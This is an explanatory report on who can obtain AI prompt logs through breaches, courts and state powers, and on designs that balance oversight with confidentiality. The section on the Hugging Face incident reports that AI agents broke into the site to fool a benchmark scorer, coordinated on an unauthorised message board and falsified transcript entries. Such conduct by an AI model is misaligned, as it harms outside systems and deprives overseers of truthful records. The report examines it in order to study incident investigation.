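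In the same month, an intruder broke into NEAR AI, which sells private access to models, through a flaw in SGLang, the free software the company uses to run models on its servers. NEAR AI (2026) confirms that the intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users, and the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents on an older system. On November 8, the intruder could also have watched requests as one server processed them, including requests in the company's confidential mode. NEAR AI doesn't claim to know whether the intruder did. Watching requests this way can work even against a company that keeps no logs.

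The largest reported exposure of one organization's prompts involves Lilli, an internal assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for itself. In March 2026, the security start-up CodeWall reported that its AI agent had got into Lilli's database in about two hours, through a part of the system that didn't require a login. The agent used SQL injection, an old technique that inserts database commands into an ordinary request.

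CodeWall said the database contained 46.5 million chat messages and that the agent could read and change all of it. The agent could also have rewritten Lilli's standing instructions, quietly altering the advice the consultants received. Because a consulting firm's messages concern its clients, the database probably contained the plans of many other companies.

McKinsey confirmed the flaw and fixed it within hours. It said that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that CodeWall or anyone else had accessed client data. Both accounts could be true if CodeWall counted the 46.5 million messages without opening them, and no theft of those messages has been established. Neither company is neutral, because CodeWall sells this kind of testing and McKinsey has clients to reassure.

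### Chats that users gave away

Some prompts became public through ChatGPT's sharing feature, which lets a user create a link to a conversation. In 2025, the sharing window included a box that made the chat "discoverable". At the end of July, the magazine *Fast Company* found almost 4,500 of these conversations in Google's search results. OpenAI withdrew the option within days and worked to have the pages removed from search engines, but the news site 404 Media reported that a researcher had already collected nearly 100,000 shared chats.

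In one of these conversations, found by the Dutch journalist Henk van Ess, the user claimed to be a lawyer for an energy multinational. The user said the company wanted to move an Amazonian community off its land to build a dam, and asked how to get the lowest possible price. No one has verified the user's identity. If the story was true, the community could have found the company's negotiating position through Google.

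Search engines indexed shared Claude chats as well, in July 2026.

Browser extensions have also collected users' conversations. In December 2025, the security firm Koi Security reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension that promised privacy, had been copying its users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other assistants since an update that July. It did this whether or not the VPN was switched on. The publisher had put the same code into seven other extensions, and together they had more than eight million users. Koi traced the data to an affiliated data broker. The publisher's privacy policy disclosed that it collected AI prompts, but few users probably read it. Google had given the extension a badge recommending it.

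A free VPN installed by an employee could have captured every prompt that employee typed, even if the company had an excellent contract with its AI provider.

### Who was at fault

| Incident | What got out, or could have | Where the fault lay | Did an outsider get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three unnamed hosts, 2026 | Requests as they arrived | The hosts' security | Yes, as the used keys prove |
| Marketplace sellers, 2026 | Prompts sent to the cheapest seller | The sellers, and a router that hid the forwarding | Yes |
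| MiniMax, 2026 | Links from prompts, possibly more | MiniMax | Unclear |
| Together AI, 2026 | Prompt samples saved for testing | Together AI and its coding agent | Yes |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Over a million log entries | DeepSeek | Wiz did; others unknown |
| 302.ai, 2026 | 17.6 million files | 302.ai | No malicious access confirmed |
| NEAR AI, 2026 | 18 agents' histories, live requests | A flaw in free software that NEAR AI used | The histories yes, the requests unknown |
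| McKinsey's Lilli, 2026 | 46.5 million messages | McKinsey | CodeWall got in; McKinsey found no access to client data |
| Shared ChatGPT chats, 2025 | Conversations with a public link | Users, and OpenAI's design | Yes |
| Urban VPN and related extensions, 2025 | Conversations in the browser | The publisher, and Google's vetting | Yes |

The customer's own staff were partly to blame only in the cases involving shared chats and extensions. In most of the other cases, the customer had done nothing unusual, and the prompts leaked because its supplier, or a company its supplier had chosen, made a mistake.

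No case in the table is a known theft of the main prompt logs of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The closest publicly known incidents involving OpenAI were smaller. In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. In November 2025, an intruder at Mixpanel, which analysed website use for OpenAI, took the names and email addresses of some of OpenAI's business users, but no prompts.

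The big companies have more money for security and more to lose, so their better record probably partly reflects better security, but it doesn't prove that their logs are safe. All three of the robbed hosts would also have reported a clean record until Dragos called. The anoni.net article notes that Dragos also recorded large American providers opening links from prompts after the model had answered. That may have been a routine security scan, but it means some system at those companies was still processing the prompts' contents.

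## Who can obtain prompt logs through the law?

Outsiders can also get prompt logs by going to court or by using a government's powers over the company that holds them. There are five main routes, and the evidence that anyone has used them to get prompts varies widely.

| Route | Who can use it | What it takes | Known use on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery in a lawsuit | The parties to the case | Relevance, at a proportionate cost | Yes, on millions of chats |
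| Criminal warrant | Police and prosecutors | Probable cause, in a judge's view | Yes |
| National-security order | Intelligence agencies | Depends on the law; often no judge approves the individual target | None made public |
| Freedom-of-information request | Anyone | A public body holds the prompts and no exemption applies | Yes, in the UK and the US |
| Direct state access | A state with power over the provider | A demand to the company, without an independent court | Alleged, but not proved in public |

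### The chats OpenAI had to keep

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to build their AI products, and other publishers later joined. The publishers wanted chat logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it, and the deleted chats might have been more likely than others to contain that evidence.

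On May 13, 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*; Wang, 2025). The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider a few days later, but she refused because it was too early to weigh the burden against the benefit, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

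Whether the order affected customers depended on their plan or contract. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) says it affected ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and companies that connected their own software to OpenAI's models without a ZDR agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise, the university version and ZDR customers were exempt. The order therefore reached many small firms. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* adds that employees who asked work questions on personal accounts may have unknowingly put their employer's information under the hold.

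OpenAI and the publishers agreed to end the general preservation duty as of September 26, 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI kept the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and that it must keep preserving the output of certain agreed accounts. A chat that an American employee deleted in June 2025 may therefore still exist. Lightcap says only a small legal and security team can open the stored chats.

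### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read chats. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample contains only consumer chats, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), so any company secrets in it come from employees who used personal accounts. The two sides then disputed whether the publishers should get the whole sample or only the relevant parts. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all of it in de-identified form.

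OpenAI (2025) set out its objections in a December court filing. The publishers and their expert had estimated that only 0.001 to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations have a particular connection to their claims or works, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI offered to find those by searching for matching text, and to let the publishers study the rest through classifiers that don't show the content. It also argued that a chat can still be harmful after names, contact details and identifying numbers are removed, because the trading strategy or journalistic investigation described in it remains. The people who wrote the chats were not part of the case and had no chance to object.

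OpenAI also complained of a double standard. It had asked for the Times' own logs from ChatExplorer, an AI tool the newspaper's staff use, and Wang had refused. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) reports that checking the over 80,000 log entries for privileged material would have taken more than 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million. At that pace, 20 million conversations would take about 325,000 hours. Wang also found the Times' logs irrelevant to the central issue, so the two decisions are consistent in law. But the people who wrote the 20 million chats, unlike the Times, couldn't ask the court to consider any privileged material in them.

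Wang accepted that users' privacy concerns were sincere but thought three safeguards addressed them. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists these as the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification of those logs, and a protective order restricting what the parties may do with the evidence. Chats that quote no articles could matter too, because they show what people use ChatGPT for, which bears on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles is fair. The Times told Fox News that no ChatGPT user's privacy was at risk. Others blamed OpenAI for having the chats. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much.

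Stein affirmed the order on January 5, 2026. Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reports that OpenAI had objected that Wang never explained why she rejected the search proposal. Stein ruled that she had adequately explained why the publishers should have the whole sample. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* confirms that the company complied.

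For an organization, OpenAI's point about content matters most, and text without names can often still be traced to its author. The practical risk is smaller than that suggests because only the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts may read the chats, and OpenAI says its controls are designed to stop them from copying irrelevant ones. Still, more people can now read the chats than users expected when they wrote them.

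The demands have grown since. Microsoft agreed to share 8.1 million logs from its Copilot assistant, according to Ars Technica. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang postponed a decision on sanctions at the same time. In July, the publishers asked again for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). That request appears to be undecided. The main question, whether training on the articles was fair use, was also still open in early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

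### Are conversations with an AI privileged?

Most companies' logs will never be involved in a case that size. It is more likely that an opponent in a lawsuit will request the company's own prompts, and whether the opponent gets them will depend largely on whether they are privileged.

The first US ruling on this was *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, knew that prosecutors were investigating when he used Claude to write reports on possible defences. He later gave the reports to his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 documents recording the chats when they searched his home, so the government didn't need to get the logs from Anthropic.

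In the US, attorney-client privilege covers communications that are between a client and a lawyer, confidential, and made to get or give legal advice. Judge Jed Rakoff held that Heppner's chats with Claude met none of these three requirements, though he thought the last was a closer call. Claude isn't a lawyer. The chats weren't confidential, because the privacy policy let Anthropic train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Heppner hadn't used Claude on a lawyer's instructions, so the later plan to show lawyers the results didn't help. Rakoff added that any privileged information from the lawyers that Heppner had typed into Claude had lost its privilege.

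A second protection, called work product, covers material prepared for litigation. Rakoff refused that as well because the lawyers hadn't asked for the reports and the reports didn't reflect their strategy at the time. He suggested the result might have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, because Claude might then have counted as their agent.

On February 10, 2026, the day Rakoff announced the decision, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The judge protected the AI materials of a woman representing herself, and held that programs such as ChatGPT "are tools, not persons". The two rulings conflict less than they seem to because, as McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes, the Michigan judge decided only the work-product question. A client can lose attorney-client privilege by sharing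 information with any outsider, including an AI provider. A client usually loses work-product protection only by sharing information with an opponent or making it likely that an opponent will learn it, and an AI provider is not normally an opponent.

Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counts at least eight rulings on this question in about four months. No appeals court had reviewed any of them at that point. Several followed *Warner*. In *Assini v. Hayward*, the court threw out a subpoena to OpenAI for a defendant's chats. But most of the people who won were representing themselves, which a company generally can't do in a US federal court. The case closest to a company's situation is *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, in which the judge privately read a company representative's ChatGPT conversations and protected most of them under a broad Texas rule.

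The manufacturer that suspects its engineer would therefore be safer if a lawyer directed the analysis of the door-badge records and the investigator used a business account with a confidentiality clause. If a security manager asked a chatbot without these protections, the engineer's lawyers might later obtain the prompt.

Even the more protective courts make exceptions. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, the court ordered production of the prompts an expert witness had used, because the other side is entitled to examine an expert's method. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a district judge's ruling that these include prompts the expert's team used to choose which documents she would read, though nobody had kept a complete record of them.

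A company's secrets can also reach a provider through its opponent in a lawsuit. Airbnb, which was suing Alan Tillman over a trademark, gave him confidential files under a protective order with a clause about AI. Tillman let a Codex workspace open the folder and argued that this wasn't uploading because the files stayed on his drive. On December 2, 2026, a Kansas magistrate judge ruled that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). Tillman conceded that Codex had reviewed an expert report. Given what Codex includes in its requests, the judge's reading describes the technology more accurately than Tillman's.

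### What happens to a trade secret

Prompts can also weaken a company's claim to a trade secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. EU law has a similar test.

Sending a trade secret to a supplier doesn't automatically end its legal protection, since companies routinely share designs with contractors under confidentiality agreements. But the US Supreme Court wrote in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. A business contract that obliges an AI provider to keep prompts confidential puts the provider in the position of an ordinary contractor, but the terms of a consumer account might not impose that duty.

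Suppose an engineer at the pump manufacturer pastes a secret casting method into a personal chatbot account, then leaves and takes the method to a rival. When the manufacturer sues, the rival's lawyers can ask for the engineer's chats and argue that pasting the method there had already ended its secrecy. They would probably cite *Heppner*, because Rakoff found no reasonable expectation of confidentiality under consumer terms.

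The argument isn't certain to work. *Heppner* wasn't about trade secrets, and a method that exists only in a provider's log still isn't generally known in the pump industry. Courts also require only reasonable measures. One employee who broke a clear, enforced policy would damage the claim less than a whole department that pasted in designs every week while managers knew and did nothing.

### Prompts as public records

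Public bodies are also exposed because anyone can request their records. In March 2025, *New Scientist* published ChatGPT prompts by Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, that it had obtained from his department under the Freedom of Information Act. The magazine believed this was the first such release anywhere. Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would reach a wide audience, and what terms such as "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. The department released only prompts from his official work.

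None of this was secret, but it showed what a minister was working on and what he didn't yet understand. Someone lobbying Kyle could have used that.

In 2025, the Washington State cities of Everett and Bellingham released thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs to journalists at Cascade PBS and KNKX under the state's public-records law. The logs showed that staff had used ChatGPT for tasks including drafting policy documents and emails to residents. The releases show that officials' prompts can count as public records, though the two cities' decisions don't bind other public bodies.

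Public records requests can also expose private companies' information. If a city employee pastes a supplier's bid into ChatGPT, the prompt may contain the supplier's prices. British and American law both have exemptions for commercially sensitive information, but the public body makes the first decision about whether to use them.

### What US authorities can demand

US police who want logs from a provider mostly rely on the Stored Communications Act of 1986. A subpoena gets them basic account details such as names, payment information and session times. Other metadata generally requires a court order based on specific facts. Large providers generally insist on a search warrant for content. A judge can forbid the provider from telling the customer, so a company might not know that investigators have its prompts. However, Justice Department guidance from 2017 advises prosecutors to ask a business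 for its data before going to its cloud provider, unless that would compromise the investigation.

The Act also stops the services it covers from giving customers' messages to private litigants, but whether it covers chatbots is unsettled. One part protects content that a company holds solely to store or process for a customer, so it arguably doesn't apply to a provider that may also train on the content. OpenAI's brief against handing over the 20 million chats doesn't cite the Act.

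In October 2025, *Forbes* reported what it believed was the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. A suspect in a child-abuse investigation had told an undercover agent about some harmless prompts, including one in which Sherlock Holmes meets a character from *Star Trek*. Investigators gave OpenAI the text and asked who had written it. They had other evidence of the suspect's identity, but investigators with a warrant and one leaked prompt from a company could also ask the provider which account it came from. *Forbes* also reported that OpenAI received 71 government requests in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information on 132 accounts.

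The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires US providers to produce logs under their control, even those stored abroad, although investigators still need the same warrant or order as for logs stored in the United States. In June 2025, a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval. Carniaux said he couldn't, but that no such transfer had ever happened.

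US intelligence agencies have a broader power under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets them compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners outside the US for foreign intelligence. A special court approves the rules once a year but does not approve each target. Targets can include foreign companies, because the law counts corporations as persons. In 2024, Congress expanded the types of companies that must comply. The government reported about 292,000 targets that year but did not say which providers it used.

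No public document shows that a US agency has used section 702 to get prompts from an AI provider. That is weak evidence that none has, since the orders are secret and companies are allowed to report them only in broad numerical ranges.

### China's law and the DeepSeek bans

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep what they know of it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that cooperation. Western officials often describe this as a duty to hand over any data on request. Some legal scholars think this description overstates the duty, because the law is vague and requires the agencies to respect people's rights. Others reply that a company in China has no independent court where it could challenge a request, so the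 exact wording hardly matters.

I find the second view more convincing for assessing a Chinese provider. But if a German company uses an American provider, no judge would individually approve it as a target under section 702 either. The main difference is that American providers can challenge an order in court and have sometimes done so.

DeepSeek's privacy policy said that it stored users' data in China, and many governments restricted its app and website within weeks of its rise to fame in January 2025. Their reasons differed:

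- Italy's data-protection authority blocked the service because DeepSeek's answers about its use of personal data were wholly inadequate. The company had claimed that European law didn't apply to it.
- Taiwan barred government agencies from using it, citing the risk of data leaking across the border.
- Australia removed it from government devices, citing the amount of data it collects and the risk that a foreign government could order the company to hand that data over in conflict with Australian law.
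- Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app from their German stores, because DeepSeek hadn't shown that data sent to China had protection equivalent to the EU's.

Most of these decisions relied on what Chinese law permits and on what DeepSeek failed to explain. South Korea's privacy regulator had firmer evidence. It suspended new downloads in February 2025 and found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to Volcano Engine, a Chinese cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had done so to improve security and the user experience, and stopped in April. The finding does not prove that the Chinese state read the prompts.

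A senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, but gave no evidence.

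## Why are prompt logs kept, and how does oversight conflict with confidentiality?

Companies keep prompt logs because somebody may later need to know what happened, and a model's work leaves few other traces. Without the logs, a court, a thief or an intelligence agency could obtain almost nothing about a company's AI use.

Providers use logs mainly to catch misuse. When attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, Anthropic recognized the attack only by looking at many requests together. A filter that checked each request on arrival and kept no record would probably have missed it.

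The organization that pays for the model needs logs for other reasons. If an agent at the pump manufacturer pays the same invoice twice, the finance director needs to see what the agent read, which instruction it followed and which command it ran. Asking the agent isn't enough, since a model can give a plausible but wrong account of its own actions. Managers also want to know whether staff are pasting confidential designs into prompts.

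Regulators and courts usually examine a decision months after it was made. A rejected job applicant who suspects that software discriminated can't prove much without a record of the software's inputs and outputs.

### What the law requires

The most explicit logging duties are in the EU's AI Act, and they don't apply yet. The Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review). *Article 19* (activeMind.legal) requires a system's supplier to keep these logs for at least six months. The supplier is whoever develops the system or sells it under its own name, such as a recruitment-software firm that rents its model from another company. Paragraph 6 of *Article 26* (European Commission) sets the same minimum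 for the organization that uses the system.

The original start date was August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on July 27, postponed it. Stand-alone systems now have until December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date in the EU AI Act's *Article 26* is August 2, 2028.

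Both six-month duties cover only logs under the party's own control, and other laws, especially data-protection law, can override them. A firm might have no logs to keep if its supplier runs everything and offers no export. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists proof of log retention among the things smaller firms are likely to lack.

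Article 12 doesn't mention prompts. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras. Those logs must record the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. The supplier of a hiring tool could arguably comply by recording times, scores and the reviewer's name, without keeping the full text of anything.

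The Act also exempts some secrets from its reporting rules. Organizations must report serious incidents, but the European Commission text lets police forces withhold "sensitive operational data", and the Act does not apply to military and national-security uses at all. Neither exception covers a manufacturer investigating its own engineer.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) discourages long retention of prompt logs, which contain a lot of personal data, including the name on the account. It allows an organization to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, a rule called data minimization, and to keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. But the GDPR doesn't directly protect a trade secret such as a pump design, because it isn't personal data.

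Lawmakers have left companies to reconcile oversight with confidentiality. A recital in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists abuse detection as one safeguard against sexual images made without consent. It suggests that companies running AI services could track and report misuse "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law", but doesn't explain how.

Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including log retention and monitoring requirement* lists the duty to report serious incidents as in force since August 2, 2026, but the supplier's duty to keep logs only from December 2027. On that timetable, the postponement could leave suppliers required to report serious incidents for sixteen months without being required to keep the underlying records.

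Financial firms must already keep records for longer. US brokers must keep communications about their business for three years under the SEC's Rule 17a-4, and regulators have fined firms well over $2 billion for letting staff do business on WhatsApp and similar apps without keeping the messages. EU investment firms must keep communications about client orders for five years, or seven if a regulator asks. The SEC's rule doesn't mention prompts, so brokers have to decide whether a request to a model counts as a communication, and a cautious broker will keep the request.

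Public bodies also face legal limits on deleting records. US federal agencies may destroy a record only when a schedule approved by the National Archives allows it, and in Britain it is a crime to delete information to block a pending freedom-of-information request. An agency that chooses zero data retention (ZDR) at its provider may therefore still have to keep its own copy of the logs.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. Neither law sets a retention period for prompts, but both depend on the developer having records. For example, SB 53 covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, which the developer could hardly recognize without a record of what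 the model did. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a developer that kept no records might never discover an incident it would have to report.

### What detailed records can establish

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three unpaid outside investigators work on its premises for six days. Two came from the evaluation group METR and one from the safety research organization Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they could and couldn't establish.

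They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and from 1.2 million entries on a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The transcripts contained the agents' actions and their chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts.

The board showed that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators matched messages to transcripts and could then tell which agent had started the board and which one had assigned much of the work.

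The agents' chains of thought showed that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they were looking for a way to fool the scorer. They also recognized that their actions were out of bounds, so a misunderstanding can't explain the break-in. Hugging Face's network records could have shown that an intrusion happened and when, but an investigator with only those records might well have guessed the wrong motive.

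Which records an organization hands over affects what investigators find. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, OpenAI added almost 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the board, and the investigators expanded and revised their report. They then tested for gaps by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that wrote each. They concluded they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

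The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified entries to show a different command from the one that ran. The falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers can't rule out subtler ones. An organization that relies on logs to supervise agents should therefore store the logs where the agents can't access them.

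Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so nobody could have read them all. The investigators instead used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis from one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they caught only later, and they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, although the report identifies the redactions that mattered.

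The investigation covered events from June 26, and the parties agreed on its terms on July 29. If OpenAI had deleted these records after 30 days, as providers do with many commercial logs, the earliest would have disappeared three days before the agreement. The board's first messages, from July 8, would have disappeared on August 7.

METR wants independent root cause investigations to become normal. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months and would need deep access. The Hugging Face incident was an easy case for confidentiality because the agents belonged to OpenAI and were working on a benchmark. If a customer's agents had done the same, investigators would have had to read the customer's source code, documents and plans to learn as much.

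### What Anthropic can see on military networks

On February 28, 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. US forces were using Maven, a targeting system built by the contractor Palantir that runs Claude and other AI tools. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, because the company has no access to that information. He added that he thought the forces had obeyed the principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that a company that doesn't know how its model was used can't know whether the forces obeyed that principle. The objection is fair unless someone at the Pentagon had told Amodei that they did.

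The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the lawsuit that followed, Anthropic told an appeals court that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon deploys them, and no "kill switch", according to an April filing covered by Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats most of the following facts as undisputed. Once Anthropic hands over the model, it can't view the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov, the version for national-security users, gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the scoring system can't block anything. The company's two restrictions therefore exist only in the contract.

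This arrangement protects the military's confidentiality very well. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis and simulation among Claude's uses, and prompts about those could reveal targets, sources and plans. No intruder or curious employee at Anthropic could obtain these prompts, though the military and its contractors still have any copies their own systems keep.

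Oversight is weaker for the same reason. If detailed records of Claude's part in the Minab strike exist, the organizations whose conduct is in question hold them. In June, The Next Web reported that the Pentagon was investigating the strike but had not publicly claimed responsibility for it.

A customer can treat even a question from its AI supplier as a threat. After an earlier raid, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether Claude had been used, and according to Scientific American the question alone raised alarm at the Pentagon. In its memorandum justifying the supply-chain label, the department complains of what appears to be the same episode. The alarm makes some sense from a counterintelligence point of view, because a supplier's questions show that it is watching particular operations.

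Withholding prompts from Anthropic didn't settle the question of trust, because a customer still depends on what its supplier built. In August, the California court ruled the supply chain risk designation unlawful, but on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate one by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design.

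OpenAI chose a different arrangement for its classified work. According to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates the classifiers that check their use, and its security-cleared staff stay "in the loop". OpenAI argues that this lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses its limits. It doesn't state whether those staff can read individual prompts. If they can, the military has accepted a greater risk of leaks in return for an outside check, because more people can read its prompts.

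### Who should be able to open the record?

Providers can argue that only they can see activity across customers. No customer could have discovered the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributed to three rival labs, and a provider that can't see how its models are used may help criminals without knowing it. But the same access would also let a provider study its law-abiding customers.

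Privacy advocates' best argument against keeping logs is that a log kept for one purpose becomes available for others, even if the company that keeps it acts in good faith. The clearest example is the court order to preserve ChatGPT users' deleted chats. But deleting logs also protects companies that want to hide their mistakes.

A security officer usually wants detailed logs inside the organization and none outside it. The officer can point out that only the organization knows whether an odd request was authorized, and that the organization bears the loss if the log leaks. A provider that saw six weeks of door-badge records in a prompt couldn't tell whether they were being used for a proper investigation or by a manager stalking an employee. But the organization's own administrators could still read logs kept inside it.

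The Hugging Face investigation is safety researchers' best evidence for keeping full prompt logs and letting outsiders read them. The motive was in the full text, and without outside readers OpenAI would have been the only judge of its own failure. But such incidents are rare and nobody knows in advance whose logs will matter, so to have the right records afterwards, a provider would have to keep a great many that nobody ever needs.

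The researchers' case for keeping logs is strongest for agents that can act on outside systems, because an agent's account of its reasons may be wrong and its mistakes can hurt people outside the firm. The case is much weaker for the purchasing analyst's question about a contract, because the analyst can explain the question to a manager and a bad answer mostly hurts the firm that asked. A sensible rule would keep more detail about what agents do than about what employees ask, although the distinction is less clear for coding agents, which send whole files.

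### Designs that ease the conflict

**The customer holds the logs.** The provider answers requests and keeps nothing, while the customer stores the full record on its own systems. Claude Gov comes close to this design. An investigator can no longer see activity across customers and has to ask the organization under suspicion for the evidence, which warns it and gives it a chance to tamper with the logs.

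Cryptography can deal with some of the tampering. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly produce a different record with the same one. If each fingerprint also covers the one before it,

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, record *n*),

then a change to any old record changes every later fingerprint. The provider need only keep the latest *h*ₙ, which reveals practically nothing about the text if the customer mixes a secret random number into each record. An investigator could then detect a missing or altered entry. The fingerprints can't show that the customer recorded the truth in the first place, and they can't force it to open the log.

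**Two parties split the key.** Here the provider may store the log, but only in encrypted form, and it holds just half of what is needed to read it. Suppose one digit of the key is 7. The software picks a random digit for the provider, say 4, and gives the customer 3, because 4 + 3 = 7. In general,

key digit = (provider's digit + customer's digit) mod 10,

where "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit of the sum. To a provider holding a 4, every key digit from 0 to 9 is still equally likely, so its share alone is worthless. The same goes for a thief or a government that gets only one share.

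Investigations are slower and can't be kept secret from the customer, who must cooperate. Investigators also can't search the stored text for a pattern that nobody had thought of earlier. If the customer refuses or loses its share, the log is permanently unreadable. A variant that requires any two of three shares lets an outside trustee replace an unwilling customer, but then the provider and the trustee can open the log without telling the customer. No version protects a prompt while the model is processing it, which is when the attacker in Dragos's experiment seems to have copied prompts.

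**Providers delete the text of prompts sooner than the scores that classifiers give them.** A classifier rates each prompt for signs of misuse, such as hacking or fraud. Suppose the provider keeps text for 30 days and scores for two years, and nobody notices a campaign of misuse until it has run for 120 days. An investigator can read only the last 30 days of prompts. For the earlier period, including how the campaign began, only the scores remain, and they measure only what the classifier was built to detect. Scores for the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have shown that they were hacking, which was their assigned task, but not why they chose that target.

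Scores can themselves expose an organization. If a bank quietly opened a money laundering investigation, its financial crime scores would rise that week. Anyone with the score table could see the change in a few minutes, while the network observer in the earlier example needed a month of traffic to suspect an investigation.

**Access to the logs comes in tiers.** Most analysts see only metadata and scores. A smaller group can open summaries, and reading the full text requires a written reason, a colleague's approval and an entry in an access record that the reader can't edit. These controls would make casual snooping riskier and give a customer's auditor a record to check, but they wouldn't stop a court order or an intruder who copies the stored logs directly.

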